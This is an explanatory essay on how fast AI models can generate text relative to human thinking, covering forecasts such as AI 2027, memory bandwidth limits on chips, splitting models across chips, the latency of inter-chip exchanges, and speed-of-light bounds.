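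Making a model smaller is an easy way to raise its token speed, but usually worsens its answers. Erdil pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 produced tokens faster than its larger successor GPT-4, yet he considered GPT-4 the faster thinker on anything nontrivial. A program could even produce random tokens very quickly. He added that anyone who ranks minds by token speed should accept that a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4.

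One of his readers suggested comparing the person and the machine only on the harder tasks that both can do. By that standard, the reader put the language models of early 2024 at 10 to 100 times human speed. The reader also expected that future systems might search through many possible answers to improve quality, which could make them slower than people on hard problems but still faster on easy ones. Reasoning models have since moved in this direction, so users can no longer predict from writing speed alone how soon an answer will come.

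Tokens might also stop being the right unit. AI 2027 describes models that feed their internal state back into their early layers instead of writing their reasoning down as text. A token carries at most about 16.6 bits, while the internal state consists of thousands of numbers, so each pass could transmit more than 1,000 times as much information. The scenario places this change in March 2027 and reports that, at the time of writing, no leading company was known to be doing this in its best models. Such a model might need fewer passes for the same thinking, but the reduction would probably be much smaller than 1,000-fold, because a pass that transmits more information does not do proportionally more thinking.

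### The chess programs of 1997

Another reader thought Erdil's whole approach was wrong, because what matters is how fast a machine can solve a problem. As far as this reader knew, whenever AI could do a task at all, it did it "far far faster" than humans. Computers that could only do arithmetic were already much faster at it than people, and AI now produced text and art much faster too, whatever their quality.

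Erdil replied that the phrase lumped together speed advantages of very different sizes. Computers multiply 32-bit whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do, but by his estimate they wrote only 20 times faster. If AI had a general speed advantage, it would be odd for it to vary so much from task to task.

A third participant defended a weaker rule, that any machine-learning system that reaches human level at a task can be made to do it significantly faster than a human. The rule excludes hand-written programs that rely on brute-force search, such as Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

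Erdil's counterexample was a kind of program that the rule leaves out. He wrote that in 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers were rated only 2,400 to 2,500, but could have played as well as the top humans given orders of magnitude more time to think.

The reply was that extra time used to favour people over programs, because people looked at fewer moves but chose them better. Programs did best in short games. A home computer of the time might also have had only 16 megabytes of memory, which would have limited how much it could gain from thinking longer.

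The first objection misses Erdil's point, because in his example only the machine gets the extra time. He noted that a person slowed tenfold would show the same pattern. The objection about memory is fairer, and Erdil did not cite a match played on such terms. Still, his example is plausible and casts doubt on the claim that AI is always far faster at whatever it does well, though not on the weaker rule about machine learning.

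Erdil also thought the stronger claim was close to a tautology. People tend to announce that AI can play a game once it beats the best humans in a normal amount of time. Nobody called the weaker Go programs of earlier years superhuman but very slow, although he thought this would have been just as accurate.

He saw some truth in another version of the claim, that machines go quickly from much slower than humans to much faster once they get close to human level. He attributed this to a rapid fall in the computation they need to compete, not to an advantage in serial speed. A participant in the same discussion added that chips had improved so much over the past few decades that anything a machine could do slowly 20 years ago would be fast by now anyway. This history is a reason to expect AI to become faster than people at the tasks it masters, but it doesn't support any particular speedup factor.

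### Claims of 10 to 100 times

Forecasts for whole AI systems tend to be much lower than 10,000 times human speed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a powerful AI could work roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a human.

One of Erdil's readers gave the same range and applied it to starting a company. The AI would look up tax law, draft a job advertisement, shortlist offices and redesign the product, all at least as well as a good human founder and 10 to 100 times faster, except when it had to wait for other people. This claim is more useful than one about tokens because it specifies the job and requires the same quality. The reader thought such a system might be decades away. Erdil thought that if something like this happened, it would be because of higher throughput or better software, not lower latency.

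AI 2027 gives figures in the same range. In its story, 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of its successor think at about 50 times human speed. Dean projects average speeds of 230 tokens a second at the start of 2027 and 430 at the end, or 23 to 43 times human speed if humans think at 10 tokens a second. But he also gives an average of about 20 times human speed for the year, and 50 times for the superintelligent AIs at its end, so these are rough guesses.

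Dean's calculations also show how much the factor depends on whether the operator wants more streams or faster ones. He considers 1,000 of the specialised chips he expects in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion weights. If each chip holds a full copy of the weights and runs 440 streams, the chips together run 440,000 streams at 45 tokens a second each. If each group of ten chips splits one copy of the weights and runs only ten streams, they run 1,000 streams at 1,350 tokens a second each, provided that communication between the chips doesn't slow them down.

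The second arrangement makes each stream 30 times faster, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. If human speed is 10 tokens a second, the same model on the same chips runs at 4.5 times human speed in the first arrangement and 135 times in the second. An operator who can split a job into many parts has a strong reason to choose the slower arrangement for its higher total output.

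Faster thinking would not speed up everything else by the same amount. In AI 2027, the coders who think 30 times faster make the company's progress on algorithms only four times faster, because of bottlenecks and because each additional unit of coding work is worth less than the last. The fourfold figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it shows that even people who expect very fast AI distinguish thinking speed from the pace of research.

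### Timing whole tasks

The best evidence would come from timing people and AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work using software tools) on the same tasks. The best-known figures that link AI to human working time come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. AI 2027 cites METR's finding that the horizon for coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. These figures don't measure how quickly a model finishes a task, so a model that takes a week over a day's human work could have the same horizon as one that takes a minute.

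A reader of Erdil's post suggested a more direct test using self-driving cars. Engineers could put the driving system in a simulation and run it faster and faster until the system could no longer keep up. This would give a speed-up factor for a complete task without converting anything into tokens. The factor would apply only to driving, but the same method could work for any job that can be simulated.

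Large software projects provide some real timings, but the timings are easy to misread. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript toolkit Bun, published an account of porting 535,496 lines of code in 11 days with AI, using about 50 parallel workflows. If the work went on around the clock, that is about 2,000 lines an hour, or one line every 1.8 seconds, which is faster than any programmer could work.

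But this is the throughput of the whole project. Each of the 50 workflows produced about 41 lines an hour on average, or one line every minute and a half. A commenter on Erdil's post had calculated that a model writing 50 tokens a second could produce 18,000 lines of code an hour, which is more than 400 times as fast. Most of the difference is probably time the agents spent reading, reasoning and testing, or waiting for people and tools.

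Each workflow's speed-up over a person depends on how fast a person would have done the port. If an engineer could port 500 lines a day, one engineer would need 1,071 working days, and finishing in 11 would be almost 100 times faster. But 50 engineers who could divide the work as well as the workflows did would finish in about 21 days, so each workflow would be only about twice as fast as a person. The rest of the speed-up would come from running 50 workflows at once.

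## Why a large model is spread over many chips

The 10,000-fold target allows about 10 microseconds per token, but a large model running on a single chip, even one of today's best, takes more than 1,000 times as long. The chip spends most of that time reading the weights from memory, as the A100 did with the small model.

### How fast one chip can read

The memory on a chip's processor is much faster to read than the chip's main memory, but far smaller. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts the H100's L2 cache at 50 megabytes. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. The chip therefore fetches some weights, uses them and overwrites them with the next ones. By the end of the pass, the first layer's weights are no longer in the cache, so the chip has to read all the weights again for the next token.

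This gives a simple upper limit on how fast one chip can write a single text:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

NVIDIA's B200 reads 8,000 gigabytes a second, so it can generate at most 8,000 ÷ 140, or 57, tokens a second with the 70-billion-weight model. That is 17.5 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, would take only about 0.06 milliseconds at the chip's advertised rate. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, August 2026), a survey, gives the same limit for the B200 and calculates limits for other chips. The table combines these limits with the time each chip needs to read its whole memory.

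| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Time to read the whole memory | 70 billion weights, 16 bits each | 70 billion weights, 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms | 24 tokens per second | 96 tokens per second |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 29 ms | 34 tokens per second | 137 tokens per second |
| B200 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 24 ms | 57 tokens per second | 229 tokens per second |

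The H100's limit of 24 tokens a second is hypothetical, because 140 gigabytes of weights don't fit in its memory. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 quadruples every limit, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

*Inference Economics of Language Models*, the research organisation Epoch AI's summary of Erdil's paper, gives a speed limit that doesn't depend on the model. Reading an H100's entire memory takes 24 milliseconds, so an H100 that has to do this for each token can't exceed 42 tokens a second. This matches Patel and Singh's specifications, since reading 80 gigabytes at 3,350 gigabytes a second takes 23.9 milliseconds. The newer B200 is no faster by this measure, because its memory and bandwidth are both about 2.4 times the H100's. To go faster, an operator has to give each chip less to read per token than its memory can hold.

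Real speeds are lower than these limits. Erdil assumes that a chip sustains about 75% of its advertised bandwidth. Besides the weights, the chip also has to read the key-value cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for the text so far. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), based on a lecture by the chip designer Reiner Pope, divides the combined size of the weights and the caches of all the texts in a batch by the bandwidth. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, Patel and Singh estimate the cache at 1.3 gigabytes for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for about 128,000. With the longer text, the B200's limit falls from 57 to 44 tokens a second.

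Many of the largest models now use a design called mixture of experts, which reduces the number of weights the chips must read to serve a single user. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyses a model of this kind with 671 billion weights, of which each token uses 37 billion. Most of its layers have 256 experts and send each token to eight. But different users' tokens need different experts. If the choices were random, a batch of 64 tokens would use 1 − (1 − 8/256)⁶⁴ of the experts, or 87%, so the chips would still have to read most of the model. The whole model also has to be held in memory, and at one byte per weight it needs more than three times the memory of a B200.

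### Cutting a matrix into blocks

Several chips can share the reading if each holds only part of every matrix. Take a matrix W that is 4,096 numbers wide and 4,096 high, and four A100s. Engineers cut W into four square blocks and store one on each chip. A layer has to multiply W by a list of 4,096 numbers, x, which they cut into a first half x₁ and a second half x₂. The two halves of the result are:

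y₁ = W₁₁x₁ + W₁₂x₂

y₂ = W₂₁x₁ + W₂₂x₂

Each of the four products needs only one block of the matrix and one half of the list. The work then goes as follows:

1. The chips that hold W₁₁ and W₂₁ receive x₁, and the other two receive x₂.
2. All four chips read their blocks and multiply at the same time.
3. The first two chips add their products to get y₁, and the last two do the same for y₂.
4. The chips pass the halves of y to wherever the next matrix needs them.

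The whole matrix takes up 34 megabytes, which one A100 reads in about 17 microseconds. Each of the four chips reads its own block, a quarter of the matrix, in about 4 microseconds and does a quarter of the arithmetic. The weights stay on their chips, which exchange only x and y, at 8 kilobytes each. But the chips have to do this for every matrix, and an exchange has a minimum delay however little data it carries.

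Engineers call this method tensor parallelism. They can also use pipeline parallelism, which divides a model by layers, giving the first 20 to one chip, the next 20 to another and so on. This makes room for a larger model but doesn't produce any single text faster, because the chips take turns and the total reading time per token stays the same. Erdil found little reason to use pipeline parallelism on NVIDIA's chips unless the model would not otherwise fit.

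### Steinhardt's square law

In 2022, when the A100 was NVIDIA's leading chip, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt calculated how much faster this kind of division could make a model run. His result rests mainly on comparing how much data a chip moves with how much arithmetic it does.

Suppose a chip holds a block m numbers wide and m high, and applies it to a batch of m texts at once. At two bytes per number, it reads 2m² bytes of weights and 2m² bytes of inputs, and writes 2m² bytes of results. It also does m³ multiplications and about as many additions. The two times are:

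time to move the data = 6m² ÷ memory bandwidth

time to do the arithmetic = 2m³ ÷ arithmetic speed

An A100 can move 2 trillion bytes and do 312 trillion operations a second. When the matrix size m is 468, moving the data and doing the arithmetic each take 0.66 microseconds, so the chip is fully busy. Halving m cuts the data to a quarter, which takes 0.16 microseconds to move, and the arithmetic to an eighth, which takes 0.08. The multiplication then takes a quarter of the time, but the arithmetic units are idle for half of it. In general, letting utilization drop by a factor of k cuts the time for each multiplication by a factor of k².

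Halving m makes the model generate each token four times as fast but only doubles the token's cost. Holding the matrix takes four times as many chips, and each group of chips handles half as many texts, so serving the same users takes eight times as many chips. Each token occupies those chips for a quarter of the time, which brings the increase in cost down to a factor of two. The width of the model doesn't affect the speed in this analysis, because a wider matrix is divided into more blocks on more chips.

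For a real cluster of A100s, Steinhardt also accounted for the network between servers, which raised the minimum time to 1.2 microseconds per multiplication. He assumed engineers would achieve only 30% to 50% utilization and added about 1.5 microseconds of delay, for a total of roughly 4 to 5 microseconds. A model such as DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, needs 160 multiplications in a row, so a forward pass would take about 0.7 milliseconds, which works out to about 1,400 tokens a second. The typical large models of the time would have needed 512 to 2,048 chips to run this way.

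The scaling formula ignores communication delay, so it predicts that speed can increase without limit. Cutting the pass from 0.7 milliseconds to the 10 microseconds needed for the 10,000-fold target would only require k to be a little over 8. Steinhardt knew that communication delay would eventually stop the gains, and Epoch AI considers it crucial to explaining why companies don't run their models much faster.

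Erdil's 2025 model includes the delay and gives far lower speeds. Its maximum for Llama 3 70B, which is the same size as Chinchilla, is 132 tokens a second on 32 A100s, less than a tenth of Steinhardt's figure. Steinhardt was probably also too optimistic about how well a chip handles small multiplications. The figures in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* imply that an A100 that finished each one in 4 or 5 microseconds would be mostly idle. The square law still explains well why spreading a model out makes it faster, but it doesn't reliably predict the size of the speedup.

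### How many chips one copy uses

A running copy of an AI model occupies a small group of the chips in a data centre, which holds many such groups. For standard AI chips, published figures range from eight to a few hundred per copy.

At the small end, a large model runs on a single server. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, says the sweet spot for mainstream models in early 2025 was one copy on a server with eight H100s. Some recent models still fit on one server. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports running a model with 284 billion weights, about 13 billion of them active for each token, on eight AMD processors in one server, and measured 89 tokens a second for a single user.

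Larger groups often fill part or most of a rack, a cabinet about two metres tall. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) gives the example of a 72-chip rack holding six copies of a model. Three copies use eight chips each to read prompts, and three use 16 each to write the answers. *LatentMoE* (2026) spreads one model's experts over 64 chips in its calculations. *RoofLang* (2026) also uses 64 chips to model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its figures imply that the model has about 850 gigabytes of weights. Each chip then reads about 13 gigabytes, which takes 1.7 milliseconds at the B200's bandwidth. A single chip with that bandwidth and enough memory for the whole model would take more than 100 milliseconds.

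The largest well-documented group belongs to the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes units of at least 32 chips in four servers for reading prompts, and at least 320 chips in 40 servers for writing answers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a smaller group for writing answers, with 144 chips in 18 servers. No single text uses all the chips in such a group at once. In the 144-chip group, each chip runs the attention step for its own users' texts, and a token's data goes to other chips only to reach its eight experts in each layer.

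Lockwood estimates that the very large model OpenAI released in February 2025 needed about 120 chips. He inferred this from its price per token, which was 15 times that of GPT-4o. He assumed that GPT-4o ran on eight chips and that OpenAI's profit margin was no higher on the new model than on GPT-4o. The price is weak evidence, since OpenAI may have set it for other reasons, but the estimate is within the range of the other published figures.

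More chips would not necessarily make these models faster. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B is fastest on 26 H100s, at 234 tokens a second, and adding more chips slows it down because the exchanges between chips take longer. When he includes cost, the best groups for five well-known models range from 7 to 100 chips. The main exceptions are chips such as Groq's, which keep all the weights in fast on-chip memory. Each holds so little that Patel and Singh count about 576 of them, in nine racks, for one 70-billion-weight model.

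The chips in a group are therefore close together. Chips in the same server are within about a metre of each other, and chips in the same rack are within about two metres. If a rack is 60 centimetres wide and holds four of DeepSeek's servers, 18 servers need a row of racks about three metres long, and 40 need a row of about six metres.

Bandwidth gives operators a strong reason to keep each copy of a model inside one rack. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA racks in which each of 72 chips can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but only about 100 to chips outside the rack. *LatentMoE* uses 64 chips to keep the experts' traffic on the faster links. Li and colleagues also report that DeepSeek runs its V4.1-Flash model at about 250 tokens a second per user, using speculative decoding. That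 is 25 times human speed if people think at 10 tokens a second.

### Why training needs a whole cluster

The picture of one AI filling a data centre fits training much better. Engineers make many copies of the model and give each a different part of the training data. After every step, the copies combine their updates so they stay identical. Lockwood, who used to work on Microsoft's training clusters, says this scales very well. A model that takes a month to train on 10,000 chips would take about three days on 100,000.

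Companies have built machines for this purpose. Lockwood cites Microsoft's Fairwater design, which connects hundreds of thousands of chips in a single network, and Amazon's Rainier, which has nearly half a million.

Once training is over, the copies no longer need to combine anything. Erdil notes that running copies side by side takes no communication beyond sending each request to the right one. Slow passes matter less in training, where a huge number of tokens can be processed in parallel, than they do for a person or program waiting for an answer, who has to wait for thousands of passes in a row. If a company used 100,000 chips to run a model that needs 64 per copy, it would have about 1,560 copies. Doubling the number of chips would double the number of copies, but each would write at the same speed.

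## The delay each time the chips exchange results

Splitting a model across several chips lets them read its weights faster, but the chips have to stop and combine their partial results several times in every layer, and each stop takes a few microseconds. In a large model, each token requires hundreds of these stops, one after another, so even very fast chips can spend much of their time waiting.

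### One exchange, step by step

Engineers call an exchange that adds up the chips' partial results an all-reduce. In the simplest version that *SiFAR* describes, each chip does the following:

1. It finishes its share of the multiplication and stores its partial result, which is a list of numbers.
2. It signals that its list is ready and waits until every other chip has done the same.
3. It fetches the other chips' lists.
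4. It adds all the lists together, number by number.
5. It signals that it has finished reading and waits for the others, so that no chip overwrites a list that another still needs.
6. It starts the next multiplication.

The waits in steps 2 and 5 are called barriers. A model divided this way needs two all-reduces per layer, one after the attention step and one after the large multiplications that follow it.

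For a single user, the chips running most leading models exchange lists of only 4 to 8 kilobytes. *SiFAR* reports that four H200s took 4.66 microseconds to combine lists of 8 kilobytes. The links between H200s carry 450 gigabytes a second (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026, *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*). At that rate, a chip can fetch the other three lists in about 55 nanoseconds, roughly 1% of the total time. Doubling the bandwidth of the links would therefore barely shorten the delay.

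### Epoch AI's four-part model

Epoch AI's model of how fast language models can run, which Erdil developed, divides the time for a forward pass into four parts:

- **Arithmetic:** the time the chips spend multiplying and adding.
- **Memory:** the time they need to read the weights and other data.
- **Network transfer:** the amount of data each chip receives, divided by the bandwidth of its links.
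- **Fixed latency:** the time it takes to start an operation or complete an exchange, however little data it involves.

Some of these parts overlap, since a chip can read one set of weights while it multiplies by another. The model allows for this, then searches the possible ways of dividing the work for the fastest one at each cost.

Erdil found that in fast generation, the delay between chips comes mostly from fixed latency, not bandwidth. Bandwidth becomes the larger source of delay only when the chips exchange more than about 10 megabytes at a time. If a layer is 10,000 numbers wide and each number takes two bytes, every text in the batch adds 20 kilobytes, so reaching 10 megabytes would take a batch of 500 texts, which is more than anyone who wanted fast answers would use.

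On a DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, an all-reduce takes 30 microseconds under one common setting of NVIDIA's communication software, even if the chips exchange only a single byte. A model with 100 layers and two exchanges per layer would then spend 6 milliseconds per token on exchanges alone. It could write at most 167 tokens a second, however quickly the chips read the weights.

Erdil also found that speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of weights and rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth. A model four times as large therefore runs at about half the speed, and doubling the speed requires about eight times the memory bandwidth. These rules give only rough estimates.

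A simple calculation shows where a cube root can come from. Suppose one chip would need a time R to read all the weights, and the total delay from exchanges grows with the square root of the number of chips, n:

time per token = R ÷ n + D × √n

D sets the size of the delay. Adding chips shortens the first term but lengthens the second. The total is smallest when the number of chips, n, is (2R ÷ D)^(2/3), and this minimum is proportional to the cube root of R. Making the memory eight times as fast therefore cuts R to an eighth but only halves the total. A larger model increases R and usually also has more layers, which increases D, so model size affects the total more than memory bandwidth does.

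### NVIDIA's limit study

Kozyrakis's 2025 design study, since retitled after its model, LIMINAL, uses a simpler formula:

time per token = the larger of arithmetic time and memory time + (exchanges per layer × layers × delay per exchange)

The formula counts only the larger of the reading and calculating times because the chips can do both at the same time. It adds the full time for the exchanges because the next step needs their results. LIMINAL assumes three exchanges per layer, one more than *SiFAR*, because it also divides the stored context among the chips. It puts the delay per exchange at 0.2 microseconds for groups of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds for larger groups.

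The table shows results for Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion weights, serving one user with a context of about 4,000 tokens. Each chip reads 4,000 gigabytes a second. The speeds come from the study, and the other columns follow from its formula.

| Chips | Reading the weights | Exchanges | Exchanges as a share of the total | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.5 ms | 0.08 ms | under 1% | 86 |
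| 32 | 2.9 ms | 0.57 ms | 16% | 290 |
| 128 | 0.72 ms | 0.57 ms | 44% | 776 |

Using 16 times as many chips makes the model nine times faster. With 128 chips, it spends almost as long exchanging results as reading from memory, so faster memory can shorten only a little more than half of the remaining time.

The same formula explains why Kozyrakis wants delays of around one microsecond. With today's memory, a large group of chips is faster than a small one even if its exchanges are slow. At 10 microseconds per exchange, 128 chips would generate more than 200 tokens a second, compared with about 80 for eight chips whose exchanges take 0.2 microseconds. But if the memory were about 30 times faster, the eight chips would need only 0.5 milliseconds per token, and the larger group would be faster only if each of its exchanges took less than about 1.3 microseconds.

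*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), a paper on automating computer design, includes a critique of the study. It calls the finding about exchange delays "worth the paper alone", but warns that the study's predictions go far beyond the conditions in which its model was checked and that the assumed delays may be optimistic. It also objects that NVIDIA's B200, the basis for the study's chip, reads 8,000 gigabytes a second, not 4,000.

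The objection about bandwidth is probably a misunderstanding, because the study seems to have counted each half of a B200 as a separate chip. The study's chip also has half the B200's memory and one piece of silicon instead of two. If the 128 chips were whole B200s, the formula would give about 1,080 tokens a second instead of 776. The warning about delays is more serious. Kozyrakis took the figures from other kinds of fast connection, not from all-reduces on 128 AI chips, and left out the time that software adds.

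### The ceiling that remains with perfect chips

Suppose the chips could read and calculate in no time at all. The exchanges would still take as long as before, and LIMINAL's assumptions give a simple ceiling for Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers:

126 layers × 3 exchanges × 1.5 microseconds = 567 microseconds per token, or about 1,760 tokens per second

DeepSeek-V3 has more weights, 671 billion, but only 61 layers:

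61 layers × 3 exchanges × 1.5 microseconds = 275 microseconds per token, or about 3,640 tokens per second

If people think at 10 tokens a second, these ceilings are 176 and 364 times human speed. The ceiling depends on the number of layers, not the number of weights, so a wide, shallow model can in principle think faster than a narrow, deep one of the same size. DeepSeek-V3's true ceiling is lower, at about 3,120 tokens a second, because LIMINAL adds 0.8 microseconds in each of 58 layers for sending tokens to their experts.

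LIMINAL predicts 661 tokens a second for DeepSeek-V3 on 128 chips, far below that ceiling, mainly because it assumes the chips read all the weights for every token, even for one user. If they read only the 37 billion weights that each token uses and shared the work evenly, the same formula would give about 2,600 tokens a second, and exchanges and routing would take up more than 80% of the time.

The ceiling also shows why Kozyrakis thought hardware could reach 2,000 tokens a second but not 10,000. The study's figure for the smaller Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, is already about 2,060 tokens a second on 128 chips. At 10,000 tokens a second, each token must take no more than 100 microseconds. Llama 3 405B's 378 exchanges would use up practically all of that time if each took 0.26 microseconds. Even at the 0.2 microseconds that LIMINAL allows for small groups, the exchanges would leave only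 24 microseconds for everything else.

### Where the microseconds go

Much of the delay comes from software and from the rules that the chips follow to keep their data consistent. Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every μs Matters*, estimated how much of it the hardware makes unavoidable. They counted only the movements of data that every all-reduce needs, on NVIDIA's GB200 chips:

- A chip reads its data from its L2 cache, which takes 0.306 microseconds.
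- The data travels to the other chips' caches, which takes 0.792 microseconds.
- Each receiving chip reads the data from its own cache, which takes another 0.306 microseconds.

The middle figure comes from passing a value back and forth between two chips and subtracting the time spent in the caches. The three steps take 1.404 microseconds in total.

Real exchanges took far longer. On four GB200s, a standard method that passes data around a ring of chips took 11.0 microseconds for small messages. Shen and colleagues cut this to 2.37 microseconds by having each chip send data to all the others at once, instead of in successive steps around a ring, and by removing synchronization barriers. The change reduced the time per token for Llama 3.1 70B by 8.7%.

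Barriers are slow because the chips have to exchange signals before or after they exchange data. Shen and colleagues found that each one takes more than a microsecond. In *SiFAR*'s tests on H200s, barriers accounted for 32% to 62% of the time for small exchanges. In *flash-comm*, Wang, Li and Zhao (2026) measured 4.33 microseconds for a single barrier on NVIDIA's B300, longer than the 3.33 microseconds their own method took for an entire one-kilobyte all-reduce. The equivalent barrier took only 1.87 microseconds on the older H200, so newer chips do not always have shorter delays.

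A chip does not need a separate signal that data has arrived if it can detect this from the data itself. One method fills the receiving memory with a special value that should never occur in the results. The chip checks the memory repeatedly until the value changes, which means the data has arrived. Another method attaches a number to each small block of data to identify the exchange it belongs to. This doubles the amount of data but adds very little delay for short messages.

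*SiFAR* removes the barriers in a different way. Its chips alternate between two areas of memory, so they don't overwrite data that another chip may still be reading. They also start fetching before confirming that the other chips are ready, then check the result and repeat the exchange if they started too early. The switch that connects the chips adds their results together. On eight H200s, this method cut the time for an 8-kilobyte exchange from 5.11 to 2.44 microseconds.

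These results give a fairly clear breakdown of the original 11.0 microseconds on four GB200s. Better methods removed 8.6 microseconds. Of the remaining 2.37, about 1 was still overhead, 0.61 came from the caches and 0.79 from the trip between chips. The time for that trip includes delays in the switch and in the circuits that drive the links, which Shen and colleagues did not measure separately.

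Distance accounts for very little of the delay. Light in glass fibre covers the height of a rack in about 10 nanoseconds, and signals in copper cable are not much slower. Even ten metres of fibre would add only 50 nanoseconds, or 3% of LIMINAL's 1.5 microseconds. Moving the chips closer together would therefore shorten the delay very little in present machines. Better circuits could shorten it much more. Kozyrakis cites Anton, a special-purpose supercomputer that passed data from one chip to the next in 50 nanoseconds.

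Adding more chips makes it harder to stay near the hardware minimum. With two GB200s, the new method of Shen and colleagues took 7% longer than the minimum. With 64, it took roughly 2.4 microseconds, about 70% longer than the minimum. This supports the criticism of LIMINAL, which uses 1.5 microseconds for groups of up to 128 chips, a figure closer to the best result for two. With a delay of 2.4 microseconds, the formula would give about 615 tokens a second for Llama 3 405B on 128 chips, instead of 776.

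### Waiting for the slowest chip

An exchange can't finish until the last chip is ready. Devraj, Bowen and Singh measured how much time this wastes by recording about 300,000 exchanges during the training of four language models on A100s, H100s and H200s. Chips of the same type, doing the same amount of work, reached the same exchange hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. On eight chips, waiting for the slowest one could take up nearly 40% of the communication time.

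The slowest chip changed from one exchange to the next, so a single faulty chip was not the cause. Devraj and colleagues traced 78% of the waiting to small differences in how long the chips took to multiply matrices. They suspected that the chips were adjusting their clock speeds independently. Holding the clock speeds constant reduced but did not eliminate the waiting, and it slowed training by up to 14%. Faster links can't shorten this kind of wait, which grows with the number of chips because a larger group is more likely to include a slow one.

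*SiFAR* found the opposite when models were generating text. After the first exchange for each token, its chips arrived almost together and spent nearly all of their time at the barriers exchanging signals. The two findings are compatible because training involves much more work between exchanges. *SiFAR*'s eight H200s had only about 16 microseconds of other work between exchanges when running Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 64 exchanges per token. A chip that ran 5% slow would hold up the others by 0.8 microseconds. That is small compared with a 5-microsecond exchange, but it would be a serious delay if the exchange took only 1.5 microseconds.

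Waiting for the slowest worker can also slow text generation on other hardware. In *Weight Placement Is Not Enough*, Li and Lu (2026) ran language models on servers with ordinary Intel processors, where up to 104 threads (parallel streams of instructions) shared the work. On the newer of two servers, the threads spent 20% to 48% of each token's time waiting. Most of that wait was for the slowest threads, while the barriers themselves took 3% to 12%. The threads had equal shares of the work, and Li and Lu could not identify why some were slower. These results may not carry over to AI chips, but they suggest that a faster signal might not remove the whole delay.

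### The cost in running systems

*SiFAR* measured the total delay from exchanges by running a model without them. This made the model's output meaningless, but the chips did all their other work as usual. Llama 3.1 8B ran 43% faster on eight H200s without exchanges. With exchanges, it took 1.43 milliseconds per token, or about 700 tokens a second, compared with 2.73 milliseconds on a single chip. Using eight chips therefore made the model less than twice as fast, though exchanges were only part of the reason. *SiFAR*'s faster exchanges raised the speed by 18.6%, recovering some of the loss.

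Exchanges take a smaller share of the time when a system serves many users at once. In a typical workload that Wang, Li and Zhao profiled, they took 1.68 milliseconds of a 14.73-millisecond step, or 11.4%. Eliminating them would have made the system only about 13% faster. When the researchers ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight B300s, their method reduced the time per token by 1.7% to 6.8%, depending on the number of users. With 32 users, the time fell from 4.38 to 4.08 milliseconds, or about 245 tokens a second for each user. Exchanges become the main obstacle when an operator instead spreads a model over many more chips to make one stream as fast as possible.

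The table shows how fast Llama 3 405B could run at each measured or assumed delay if only the exchanges took time. It uses LIMINAL's count of 378 exchanges per token and a human speed of 10 tokens a second.

| Exchange | Delay | Most tokens per second | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte on eight H100s (Erdil) | 30 µs | 88 | 9 |
| Ring method on four GB200s (Shen and colleagues) | 11.0 µs | 240 | 24 |
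| Usual method on eight H200s (*SiFAR*) | 5.11 µs | 520 | 52 |
| Improved method on eight H200s (*SiFAR*) | 2.44 µs | 1,080 | 108 |
| Improved method on four GB200s (Shen and colleagues) | 2.37 µs | 1,120 | 112 |
| Assumption for large groups (Kozyrakis) | 1.5 µs | 1,760 | 176 |
| Hardware minimum on GB200s (Shen and colleagues) | 1.404 µs | 1,880 | 188 |
| Needed for one token every 10 µs | 0.026 µs | 100,000 | 10,000 |

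If each layer needed only two exchanges, the speeds in every row but the last would be 50% higher, and the delay in the last row could be 0.04 microseconds. The measured delays come from groups of four or eight chips, and delays would probably be longer in a group large enough to approach these ceilings.

Better software has already closed most of the gap between the first row and the hardware minimum. The remaining gap, from 1.404 microseconds to 0.026, is more than 50-fold, and software alone cannot close it on these chips. At 26 nanoseconds per exchange, distance would matter too, because light in glass fibre travels only about five metres in that time.

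## How distance and the speed of light limit one fast mind

Distance causes very little of the delay when today's chips exchange results. It would matter far more in a machine that thought 10,000 times faster than a person, because a signal could not travel far in the time available for each step. The machine's maximum size depends mainly on how many times its parts have to wait for each other during a single thought.

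### Bostrom's calculation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked how large a brain could be if a signal had to travel between any two parts and back in less than 10 milliseconds. A biological brain would have to be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic one could be 6.1×10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet.

Both figures are the volumes of spheres, and they are easy to check. A round trip of 10 milliseconds leaves 5 milliseconds in each direction:

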